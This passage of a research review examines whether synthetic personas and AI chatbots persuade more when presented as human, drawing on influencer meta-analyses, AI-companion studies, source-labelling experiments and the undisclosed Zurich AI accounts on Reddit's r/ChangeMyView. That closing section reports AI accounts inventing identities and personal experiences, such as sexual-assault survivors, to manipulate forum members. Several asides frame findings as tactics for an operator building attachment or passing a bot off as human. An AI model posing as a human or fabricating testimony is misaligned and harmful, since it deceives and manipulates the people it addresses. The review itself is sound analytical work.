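Pan and colleagues conclude that identification matters most for attitude and engagement, and the content of the posts for intention to buy, but the differences are small. The plausible range is 0.52 to 0.76 for enjoyable posts and 0.47 to 0.56 for credibility, so even the largest gap in the last column could be slight. When they analyzed several characteristics together in a statistical model, credibility was still linked to attitude and engagement but no longer to intention to buy. The model fits the data poorly on one common measure (an RMSEA of 0.15, where analysts usually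 want less than 0.08), so its separate paths deserve limited confidence.

*A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain, 2025) pooled 135 experimental studies that compared creators with other ways of endorsing a brand. Creators produced more engagement and intention to buy than celebrities or the brand's own posts. In the paper's model, the creators' credibility and attractiveness appeared to explain this advantage.

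The disagreement arises largely because the two teams made different comparisons. Moji Barari and colleagues examined what changes when a different endorser promotes the product, which is close to a source effect. Studies of that kind can show that the endorser adds something, but they can't show whether the endorser matters more than the post unless they also vary the post's quality. Pan and colleagues could compare the two, but mostly through ratings from followers who already knew whose posts they were judging. Students at Yale judged the same article better reasoned when it carried a trusted name, so followers' enjoyment of a post probably includes some liking for its author, and part of the effect attributed to the post may come from the author.

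The two analyses also differ on audience size. Pan and colleagues found no reliable link between a creator's follower count and intention to buy. In the experiments that Moji Barari and colleagues pooled, creators with small and medium-sized followings drew more engagement, while those with larger followings had more effect on intention to buy. An operator who mainly wants replies and shares might do well with smaller accounts, which are also easier to build.

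### When agreement comes before attachment

These correlations are much larger than the effects in source experiments. Credibility has a correlation of 0.51 with intention to buy, which corresponds to 26 percent of the variance, compared with 3 or 4 percent in the experiments that Kumkale and colleagues pooled.

Some of the gap is a matter of arithmetic. Questionnaires measure feelings imprecisely, which weakens correlations, and Pan and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each correlation by the square roots of the two scales' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.85, a correlation of 0.43 in the raw answers becomes

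0.43 / (√0.85 × √0.85) = 0.43 / 0.85 ≈ 0.51

The correction is standard practice, but it does not show which variable influences the other. It also cannot remove the effect of respondents' answering habits. For example, someone who gives high ratings throughout a survey will rate the creator as credible, the posts as enjoyable and their own wish to buy as strong.

The larger problem is that people choose whom to follow. In an invented example, 500 of a town's 1,000 residents support a new tram line and 500 oppose it. A local creator who favours the tram changes no one's mind, but 300 supporters and 50 opponents grow attached to the creator, because supporters like hearing their own view.

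| | Support the tram | Oppose the tram |
|---|---|---|
| Attached to the creator | 300 | 50 |
| Not attached | 200 | 450 |

In a survey, 86 percent of attached residents would say they support the tram, compared with 31 percent of other residents, even though the creator has persuaded nobody. The correlation between attachment and support would be 0.52, about as large as those in the marketing studies.

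Researchers have been slow to study how attachments to media figures develop over time. Surveys made up 59 percent of the studies in Schramm and colleagues' review. Experiments made up 25 percent, up from less than a fifth before 2016. Forster describes decades of one-off surveys that measured bonds people already had, followed by experiments that studied bonds without the repeated viewing that normally produces them. Studies that follow people over time have only recently become more common, and some of their results do not fit current theories of how these bonds grow.

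Earlier marketing studies mostly asked people whether they would buy something and seldom recorded whether they did, according to the web appendix to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers*. Pan and colleagues found only one study that related a creator's credibility to sales. Its 417 observations gave a correlation of 0.09, with a plausible range from −0.01 to 0.18. One study is a weak basis for any estimate, but even the top of that range is far below 0.51.

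Researchers can avoid self-selection by randomly assigning people to spend weeks with a messenger. Without random assignment, a strong bond between a persona and its followers is poor evidence that the persona changed their views.

### Human and virtual influencers

Virtual influencers are computer-generated characters that promote products, tell stories about their lives and pose for pictures like human creators. They range from cartoons to characters that could pass for real people in photographs. Experiments on them come closest to showing what happens when a persona has no person behind it, although marketing teams may still write everything the characters say.

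*A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers* (Chu, Looi and Liu, 2026) pooled 46 experiments. People had less favourable attitudes towards virtual influencers and their messages than towards human ones, but both kinds influenced people's intentions and behaviour equally. The disadvantage appeared when a virtual influencer had few followers or the experiment did not show the number, and was negligible when the influencer had many.

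By contrast, Moji Barari and colleagues found human creators relatively more effective than virtual ones. Their appendix lists earlier papers in which the human did better, the virtual influencer did better or neither had an advantage. Because individual results vary so much, two analyses that include different studies and outcomes can easily disagree. Both analyses are compatible with a modest human advantage that affects how people feel about a messenger more than what they do.

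*How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* (2026) combined 76 studies, with 64,545 participants, on what makes virtual influencers effective. Influencers that looked, moved and expressed emotion like humans were associated with a stronger intention to buy, partly because they were also seen as more credible. Follower count had no significant effect. This does not necessarily contradict Chu and colleagues, because a large following could make people more comfortable with an artificial figure without making them want the product.

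The most important question about synthetic personas is whether the audience believed they were human. Chu and colleagues grouped virtual influencers by appearance and by follower count, but neither grouping shows whether viewers knew the figures were artificial. Viewers can tell that a cartoon is artificial, but they may not realize that a lifelike face is. Human-like figures outperformed anime-like ones on people's perceptions of the source and on their intentions. But the two types differ in visual style as well as in how likely viewers are to mistake them for humans, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that mistake.

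When viewers know that a figure is artificial, they have no basis for believing its claims to human experience, such as having tasted a coffee or worn a pair of shoes. According to the Advertising Research Foundation, virtual influencers depend heavily on working with brands that suit their high-tech identity. Such an influencer may speak credibly about headphones, but a fictional nurse would lose most of her authority once patients learned she was artificial.

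Viewers who mistake a generated woman for a real one have the same information about her as they would about a human stranger with the same face and posts. Unless something in her pictures or writing arouses suspicion, the results for human influencers in these experiments are therefore a better guide to her influence than the results for virtual ones. The difference between viewers' attitudes toward human influencers and their less favorable attitudes toward virtual ones gives a rough idea of what she would lose if her followers found out. The real loss could be greater, because an openly virtual influencer has not deceived anyone.

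Brief exposure limits all of this research. MediaCat's *Influencer study* describes an experiment in which participants saw a cartoon-like virtual influencer, a realistic one or a human from a stock photograph. Each came with an Instagram profile text and one sponsored post, and attitudes towards the brand were similar for all three. Participants had only just met these figures, so they had no time to form a lasting bond. *From anthropomorphism to prosocial intention* notes that experiments have found parasocial reactions to virtual influencers. Yet *How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* leaves parasocial interaction out of its analysis because too few studies reported the necessary correlations.

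### How attachment to AI companions develops

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companions are not synthetic personas, because they are openly artificial, but they show how quickly people bond with a chatbot that answers at once, at any hour and for as long as the user wants.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who already used companions and had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw the new chatbot quite differently from their own companions, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge. How they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new one, which suggests that much of the relationship comes from the user.

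Three chats are very few, and the generic chatbot had no appealing life story. But everyone in the study had already taken to an AI companion, so people who find the idea absurd might respond differently. The study also had no comparison group that answered the same questions without chatting, so some of the convergence may have come from people getting used to the questionnaire.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether closeness to an AI system depends on the information it has about its user. For five days, 992 people talked with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. For one group, the model started afresh each day. For another, it received summaries of earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a profile drawn from a long survey about the person's life, personality and hobbies.

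Over the five days, people changed how close they felt to the model and how competent and useful they thought it was. These changes had more to do with repeated contact than with personalisation. If this carries over to personas, an operator would gain more from bringing someone back every day than from compiling a file on them. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information, which could matter to an operator who wants to learn secrets.

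Akbulut and colleagues randomised personalisation but not contact, since every group talked to a model every day. Their evidence on the role of contact therefore comes from change over time, without a no-contact group for comparison. They planned for 380 people per group to detect differences of 0.30 SD but ended up with about 330, so they could have missed a smaller effect of personalisation on closeness. They also instructed the model not to escalate the emotional content of conversations, after it sometimes did so in a pilot. An operator trying to build attachment would have no reason to add that instruction.

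### Does a warmer chatbot change more opinions?

Few of these studies measured opinions about anything except the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to chatbots that varied in how much they sought a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking had some effects on attachment. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations did not make it more appealing or change users' social and emotional health, but it did make people see the chatbot more as a friend than as a tool. Someone who sees a chatbot as a friend will not necessarily adopt its view of immigration.

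*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) is a better test of persuasion. Its 407 participants read about Harborview, an invented city planning a system of flood barriers. Experts advised setting money aside for the project's risks, at the expense of other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and said how confident they were in the experts. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, and participants answered again.

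The assistant drew on the same prepared arguments for everyone, so only its manner varied. It was warm with half the participants, greeting them, praising their questions and using emojis. It also explained its points through the participant's own work, studies or hobbies for half of them. There were four versions of the assistant, one for each combination of these two features.

The plain version, which had a neutral tone and no personal references, reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding only warmth or only personal references made the assistant less persuasive. Adding both restored its persuasiveness but did not raise it above the plain version's. In all four groups, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, and any differences in rejection rates between groups were too small to detect.

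Emojis and compliments convey only limited warmth, and a single session is too short for attachment to form. A friendly manner might help more after a month, when praise no longer comes from a stranger. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a pleasant persona is automatically persuasive. Participants who trusted the assistant more were more likely to be persuaded and to follow its advice, but neither warmth nor personal references worked by increasing trust. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly relied on the assistant more without trusting it more.

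The quality of the reasons also matters. In a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues, summarised by Akbulut and colleagues, people rarely adopted an AI system's moral advice when its justification was bad. Warmth can weaken the reasons. Work by Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Yazan and colleagues, shows that training a language model to sound warmer can make it less accurate and more inclined to agree with its user. An agreeable persona may keep its followers longer, but it cannot change their views much if it endorses whatever they already think.

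The romance-scam trial by Gressel and colleagues is still the strongest evidence that a bond with a chat partner affects behaviour. But its participants were only doing a favour, and because people do favours even for friends whose politics they reject, the trial doesn't show that such a bond changes beliefs. In a study by Carrillo and colleagues, most participants kept their convictions after weekly chats about public issues.

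## Experiments that change who an AI persuader is said to be

A language model can hold a thousand conversations in the same manner under any name researchers give it, which no human actor could do. So experimenters can now change the stated source of a live conversation, as the Yale researchers did with printed articles. The conversations still vary because people reply differently. If a label makes people argue harder, the model has harder arguments to answer, and the label's measured effect includes any difference this makes.

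### An AI system or a human expert

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o try to talk 955 people out of a dubious belief. Of these, 506 had described a conspiracy theory they believed. The other 449 had none to describe, so they gave another belief that most experts would reject. Everyone rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two rounds of messages with the model. The researchers introduced the model to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert", and had it write in either a neutral or a more human-like style.

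Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the introduction nor the style made a detectable difference (all relevant p-values were above 0.25).

Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are under one statistical model than under another. Their simpler model used only the type of belief and the person's starting confidence. The fuller one added the introduction, the style and all their combinations. The data were about 518,000 times more likely under the simpler model. The factor is so large partly because the fuller model had six extra terms, and every term that explains nothing counts against it. Nine to the sixth power is about 531,000, so the evidence against any one term is closer to nine to one.

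The word "expert" only implied that the partner was human. When participants in that group described the conversation, 45 percent clearly took their partner for a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people quit the study in the expert group (47.5 percent) than in the AI group (42.7 percent), but the result also held when the researchers counted everyone who quit as unpersuaded.

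*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with written messages. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated text, with its factual errors corrected, about one of four policies, such as geoengineering or salaries for college athletes. One group was told that an "expert AI model" had written the text, another that a "policy expert" had, and a third was told nothing about the author. On average, the texts moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

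People moved 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, with a 95 percent interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. Compared with no label, the AI label made a difference of 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The data therefore exclude a change of 2 points or more from labelling an unlabelled text as AI. The comparison between the two experts is more relevant to a persona that claims to be human, but it is less conclusive, because its interval includes a loss of 2.89 points, about 30 percent of the average effect. When Gallegos and colleagues left out the 86 people who did not believe their label, the estimated loss grew to 1.82 points, with an interval that only just included zero. Older people also responded less well to the AI label relative to the human one.

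Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies. Earlier research found the largest source effects where people had no settled opinion, so attributing the message to a human had a good chance of making it more persuasive. But both labels described the source as an expert. Like Boissin and colleagues, they compared two sources that many people would find credible, whereas the classic experiments compared a credible source with a dubious one.

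In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), participants discussed a false or unsupported political belief with ChatGPT, which the researchers introduced as itself, as a human expert or as a layperson. People became less certain of their beliefs under all three labels. The expert label increased this effect but the ChatGPT label did not, so an operator might still make a chatbot more persuasive by passing it off as an expert.

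Other research is similarly mixed. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises Huang and Wang's 2023 analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators did not differ in their influence on attitudes or behaviour, but AI had less influence on what people intended to do. The analysis largely predates chatbots as capable as GPT-4o. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* covers work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made messages less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss.

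### An American or a Chinese chatbot

People have a reason to doubt the motives of a chatbot from a rival country, as well as its competence. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced GPT-4o to 403 American adults as either DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Participants debated the model for three rounds about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid, and the model argued against their initial view.

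Before the debate, people had less faith in the goodwill and integrity of the supposedly Chinese model (0.26 SD less "human-like trust"), but they trusted both models equally to work well. After the debate, attitudes had moved about 10 points on a 100-point scale towards the model's position, and the label made no significant difference (p = 0.30). The Bayes factor favoured no difference by 12 to 1, and an equivalence test excluded a difference of 0.28 SD or more (p = 0.037).

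That limit of 0.28 SD is wide. The debate itself moved people by 0.59 SD, so the test rules out only label effects of roughly 5 points or more, about half the debate's own effect. For the surveillance debate alone, where a Chinese origin should have mattered most, the Bayes factor was only 3.5, and the sample was too small to establish equivalence.

Liu and colleagues got a more precise result from the transcripts. They had a newer model, GPT-5.5, rate how much each of the participants' 1,209 messages agreed with the statement under debate, without showing it the label. Between the first and last rounds, participants shifted equally towards the AI's position under both labels, and the data rule out a difference of 0.20 SD or more. Only 10 messages disparaged the AI or its origin, and the proportion was similar for the two labels.

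People can therefore trust a source less and still accept its arguments, at least in a short debate, so surveys of trust in a persona are a poor guide to its influence. The supposedly Chinese model may also have benefited from its introduction, which praised it as a technological achievement and gave no hint of a political agenda.

### Two experiments in which identity mattered

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, did give people a reason to suspect an agenda. They had 2,144 Americans chat with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the opposing party. The strongest warning also showed a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. Such a warning goes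 further than disclosing an intention to persuade, because it identifies whose side the speaker is on.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less (interval 16 to 40 percent). People who had read that warning also wrote and argued more. In the debates that Liu and colleagues ran, a 28 percent drop in persuasion would have been about 3 points, too small for their equivalence test on attitudes to rule out.

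The largest effect comes from the experiment whose chat partner most resembled a synthetic persona. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited British and American opponents of the COVID-19 vaccine who believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them for three rounds. The researchers told one group that they were talking to an AI and another that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. They supported the second story with a background, delayed replies, occasional spelling mistakes and sessions held only during office hours. Both groups received answers in the same human-like style.

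Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points out of 100 under the AI label. The drop was 5.9 points larger under the human label (interval 2.6 to 9.2), and all three invented people were about equally persuasive. Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to work better because people would find a machine more neutral. Participants instead rated the supposed human as more neutral, and those who saw their partner as neutral tended to change their minds more.

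Some of this gap may come from how the researchers selected participants. They removed 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that their partner was human, and the AI group had no equivalent doubters to remove. People who see through a persona may also be harder to persuade. The remaining 182 people in the human-label group lowered their confidence by about 13 points. If the 87 doubters had not changed their confidence, the average drop for the full human-label group would have been about 8.8 points, leaving a gap of less than 2 points. If the doubters had lowered their confidence as much as the AI group did, the gap would have been about 4 points.

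The table converts the label effects into approximate shares of the persuasion achieved, so that experiments with different scales can be compared.

| Experiment | Identity change | Persuasion lost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | From human expert to AI expert | 11% | 8% gain to 30% loss |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | From no warning to a warning of partisan bias | 28% | 16% to 40% loss |
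| Ballot and colleagues | From an invented human to an AI | 45% | 20% to 71% loss |

A loss of 20 to 30 percent fits all three intervals, so the null and positive results conflict less than their titles suggest. The true effect may still differ between settings. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health questions, and that attitudes towards chatbots had become more negative since the earlier experiments. The invented humans in their study also had a background and a plausible reason for the conversation, whereas Boissin and colleagues used only an unnamed expert.

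### Openness to opposing arguments

Ballot and colleagues had reason to expect an advantage for the AI label. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) attributed the same text to either an AI or people and studied how people responded when it opposed their views. *Stanford's AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four of their experiments. People who thought an AI had produced the opposing arguments were more receptive to them in the first two experiments, more willing to share them and look for further information in the third, and felt less animosity towards the other side in the fourth. Tormala explains that people see an AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

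Willingness to listen comes before changing one's mind, so these results are compatible with a null effect on attitudes. It also matters which kind of human the AI is compared with. Tormala describes people dismissing a human opponent as uninformed, biased and out to win. An operator can avoid that reaction by presenting a persona as a member of the reader's own group who has come to doubt its position. The Stanford comparison does not cover such a persona.

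News readers seem less open to AI sources. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted news attributed to AI as little as news from sources on the opposing political side, and were just as unwilling to read it. They strongly preferred like-minded sources. So in a feed where people choose what to read, a persona that passes for a like-minded human could reach readers who would skip an openly AI account, even if both were equally persuasive once read.

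*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* provides tentative evidence in the other direction. Participants who thought they had debated an AI had 37 percent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who thought they had debated a human. But these beliefs weren't randomly assigned, and participants who were persuaded may have preferred to think their opponent was an AI.

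### Facts as an explanation for the small effects

According to the leading explanation, a chatbot persuades mainly by supplying many relevant factual claims, which it can do under any name. *Just the facts* varied the features of debunking conversations across eight groups totaling 1,297 people, and the debunking effect persisted under most of the changes.

The largest body of evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three experiments with 76,977 British participants, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. For each conversation, the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies. These included focusing on facts and evidence, telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and simply trying to be as persuasive as possible.

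The factual strategy worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more of these claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38). Ten more claims would therefore be associated with about 3 points more persuasion, which is slightly more than the largest loss from an AI label consistent with the main comparison by Gallegos and colleagues.

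Differences in the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75 percent among models that their developers had already refined for general use. These percentages describe why some combinations of model and instruction worked better than others, not how much of the persuasion was caused by facts. The experiments did not compare speaker identities, so they cannot show how the influence of a speaker's identity compares with that of facts.

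It is also unclear how the claims affect listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instruction to use facts, not the number of claims, and that instruction may make a model sound more confident as well as more informative. People may be weighing the evidence, or a long list of claims may simply impress them. Someone who weighs the evidence has little need of the speaker's credentials, but someone impressed by the number of claims is relying on a cue and might respond to others, such as the speaker's identity.

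The claims' effectiveness does not seem to come from their accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, versus fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Falsehood itself did not appear to help, since telling another model to invent information made its claims less accurate without making it more persuasive.

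### From attitudes to actions

Facts seem to matter less when the aim is to get people to do something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions by entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

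The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, a moderate link is still possible. The approximate confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the interval for the second is wider.

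The results for information follow the same pattern and are easier to interpret. In the first experiment, versions that people said taught them more changed attitudes more (correlation 0.87) but did not gain more signatures (−0.15). In the second, the factual strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at gaining signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did.

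The identity experiments measured beliefs, attitudes and willingness to engage with an argument, so their null results don't show whether identity affects what people do. A persona might add little to an argument about nuclear disarmament and still help get supporters to sign a petition. The petition experiments did not test this, because they did not vary the speaker's identity, but their openly artificial persuaders did gain many signatures.

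### Sounding like a member of the group

A persona can convey an identity through its wording without stating it. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), with 4,955 Americans split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. They told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of one party while arguing for or against vaccine mandates, deportations or the claim that US elections are rigged. Other participants read messages GPT-4 wrote without a partisan role.

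Messages in the voice of the reader's own party were not reliably more persuasive than messages in the voice of the opposing party. The gain was 1.7 points on a 100-point scale when the messages argued for a position (p = 0.11) and 0.6 points when they argued against it (p = 0.60). For messages arguing for a position, the data are also consistent with a gain of nearly 4 points. Compared with messages written without a role, those in the voice of the reader's party were about 1 point more persuasive when arguing for a position and about 1 point less persuasive when arguing against it, but chance could explain both differences.

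A matching voice did help in two cases, adding 4.3 points to the effect of the argument that elections are rigged and 3.7 points to that of the argument against vaccine mandates. Both results remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. An average across topics could therefore hide a few on which a matching voice helps.

This was a weak test of group identity because Hackenburg, Ibrahim and their colleagues had forbidden GPT-4 to name its party, and readers identified the intended party only 46 percent of the time. The party would be much easier to identify if a persona had a party slogan in its profile.

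Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, made the affiliation explicit. British and American participants stated a political view, and a language model wrote a counterargument as a supporter of their own party, a supporter of another party or someone with no stated party. Participants thought supporters of their own party much less extreme than supporters of another. The supposed writer's party made no difference to how open participants were to other views, but evidence and a respectful tone made them more open. None of these features detectably changed their position on the issue, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether party membership can strengthen an argument that does persuade.

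### How a chat experiment differs from life with a persona

Most of these experiments guaranteed attention. Liu and colleagues required at least ten words per message and hid the button to continue until participants had finished all three rounds. The British participants in the 76,977-person experiments, however, could leave after two exchanges without losing their fixed payment. They stayed for seven on average, so some evidently found the conversation interesting. But they had signed up for a paid study, and people online may not give nine minutes to a stranger who starts an argument.

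Participants also chatted for only a few rounds, too few for a persona to build a history of good advice, shared jokes or correct predictions. Only much longer studies could show what such a history adds. The invented experts and trainees had no followers, so nobody had seen friends share their posts or watched them answer critics for a year. The experiments therefore measure the effect of how a persona is introduced, which is only a small part of what an established persona offers its audience.

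Few of the false identities included a claim to lived experience. Even the trainees that Ballot and colleagues invented gave a reason for having the conversation but did not offer their own lives as evidence. Yet a human identity may help most when the speaker draws on personal experience. In surveys that Stanford describes, people read political messages without knowing who had written them. They attributed the strength of the human-written messages to narrative and personal experience, and that of the AI-written messages to logic and facts. Storytelling was less effective than facts in the 76,977-person experiments, but an openly artificial speaker has no personal experiences to describe.

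Testimony also makes it hard to separate the source from the message. If a persona says that it nursed patients through a drug's side effects, the statement counts as evidence only if a nurse is speaking. Labeling the persona as an AI would expose the same statement as a fabrication. Changing the stated source of a list of published statistics weakens the argument much less. The null results come mainly from impersonal arguments of that kind, so they are a poor basis for predicting how a fictional nurse's followers would react to learning that she had never worked on a ward.

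## The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-operated accounts on r/ChangeMyView without telling its members. Several accounts claimed personal experiences that a language model cannot have had, such as being raped. Laboratory tests of how a messenger's stated identity affects persuasion have mostly left out such claims, and their participants knew they were in a study.

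The Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView has almost four million members. A member posts a view and invites others to argue against it, and every direct reply must challenge some part of it. Posters who change their minds reply to the successful comment with the symbol Δ, called a delta, and explain what persuaded them. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, found the forum useful for research because the people whose views are being challenged award the deltas themselves, and they award them for particular arguments.

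### How the accounts worked

The researchers described their method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they later decided not to publish. Their software picked out new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, then randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the models that wrote the reply saw only the post's title and text.
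- **Personalisation:** another model first read up to 100 of the poster's recent posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The models writing the reply received these guesses.
- **Community aligned:** the reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas.

The researchers generated 16 candidate replies to each post, and a judge model selected one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content before an account posted it, usually after a delay of at least 10 minutes.

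According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 of them had been shadow-banned, which hid their posts from everyone else. The other 13 kept posting, together making about 10 to 15 comments a day.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces some of the accounts' comments. In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one account posted as a man who said that a 22-year-old woman had targeted him and several other boys when he was 15. Another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". A third said it worked at a domestic violence shelter and had seen how talk of "men vs women" hurt the most vulnerable. None of the three conditions, as the draft describes them, called for an invented identity,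 and the draft does not mention that the accounts used any.

### The success rates in the withdrawn draft

| Source of the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

The first three rows are a randomised comparison. The success rate was only 1.2 percentage points higher when the posters were profiled. If the three groups were about equal in size, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of nearly 10. Replies from a model trained on the forum's own winning comments succeeded about half as often as the generic ones. Imitating the forum's style may have made them less persuasive, but the other two conditions also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so the choice of models may account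 for some of the gap.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed fewer than half of them, the 478 that had not since disappeared. If posters irritated by a reply were more likely to delete the whole discussion, the count would have excluded those failures. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7 percent. This is less than half the rate in the two best conditions but still well above the human figure.

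A delta is also a crude measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026) describes it as an idiosyncratic yes-or-no signal from one person that almost certainly misses smaller shifts. A delta can also exaggerate how much someone's view changed. The draft gives the example of a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects. He awarded one delta for factors he had ignored and another for the suggestion that all teachers should earn more, though neither required him to give up much of his original view. Nobody measured posters' opinions before and after, or asked again a month later. Posters had also volunteered to be argued with, which makes them unusually open to persuasion.

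### Why the human rate is a poor benchmark

The rate at which human commenters win deltas depends heavily on which comments the analyst counts. In the social and political discussions covered by *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022), 38,165 of 3.69 million comments won a delta, or 1 percent. Among comments that the original poster answered, the rate was 7 percent. The Zurich draft counted only direct replies to the post and credited each with any delta awarded in the discussion below it, which produced a rate of 2.7 percent. The 7 percent figure would be too demanding a benchmark, since the AI accounts' rate includes comments that the poster ignored, but the range of human rates makes "six times better than humans" an unreliable comparison.

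Human commenters also chose which posts to answer and when. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The AI accounts usually replied early. The draft reports that its results held after adjusting for how soon a comment appeared, but that adjustment can't correct for differences in effort. The AI comments had a median length of 226 words. Comments in the forum's discussions from 2013 to 2015 had a median of 59 words, according to Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, although that figure includes brief replies further down a thread. Each AI comment was also chosen over 15 alternatives, while many people presumably posted the first thing they thought of.

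The draft partly addresses this by comparing the accounts with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised replies did better than about 99 percent of them, and better than 98 percent of those who had already earned 30 deltas. This is stronger evidence that the AI accounts argued well, but those users still chose which discussions to join. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) adds that the researchers had no controls for bots or trolls, so some of the users the accounts persuaded may have been other AI systems.

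### What the accounts said about themselves

After the experiment became public, Reddit let the forum's moderators release an archive of the AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts. In 42.9 percent of these comments, the account adopted an identity, such as a nationality, a profession or the experience of being a survivor. The accounts claimed authority from personal experience in 64.7 percent of the comments, and from formal training or professional credentials in only 3.9 percent.

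The accounts rarely relied on the kind of credential that most source experiments have tested. Instead, they told stories about themselves, which were fabricated because an AI wrote the comments. Most of the identities were probably milder than those in the news coverage; one comment in the sample, for example, just mentions working in tech.

The figure for adopted identities is better supported than the one for personal experience. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity classifications by hand and found no systematic errors. For appeals to authority, they relied on earlier validation of the same coding scheme. One of their examples of an appeal to experience is a comment defending school detention, but its opening lines contain nothing personal.

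Most human counterarguments on the forum make no claim to authority, according to earlier studies that Jaidka and Ahmed use for comparison. When people do claim authority, they rely on their own experience more than on outside sources. The AI accounts used both far more often than people do, but they relied more on outside sources such as laws and research, which they cited in 74.8 percent of comments. They also disagreed with or corrected the poster in 93.3 percent of comments, whereas people disagree and concede about equally often.

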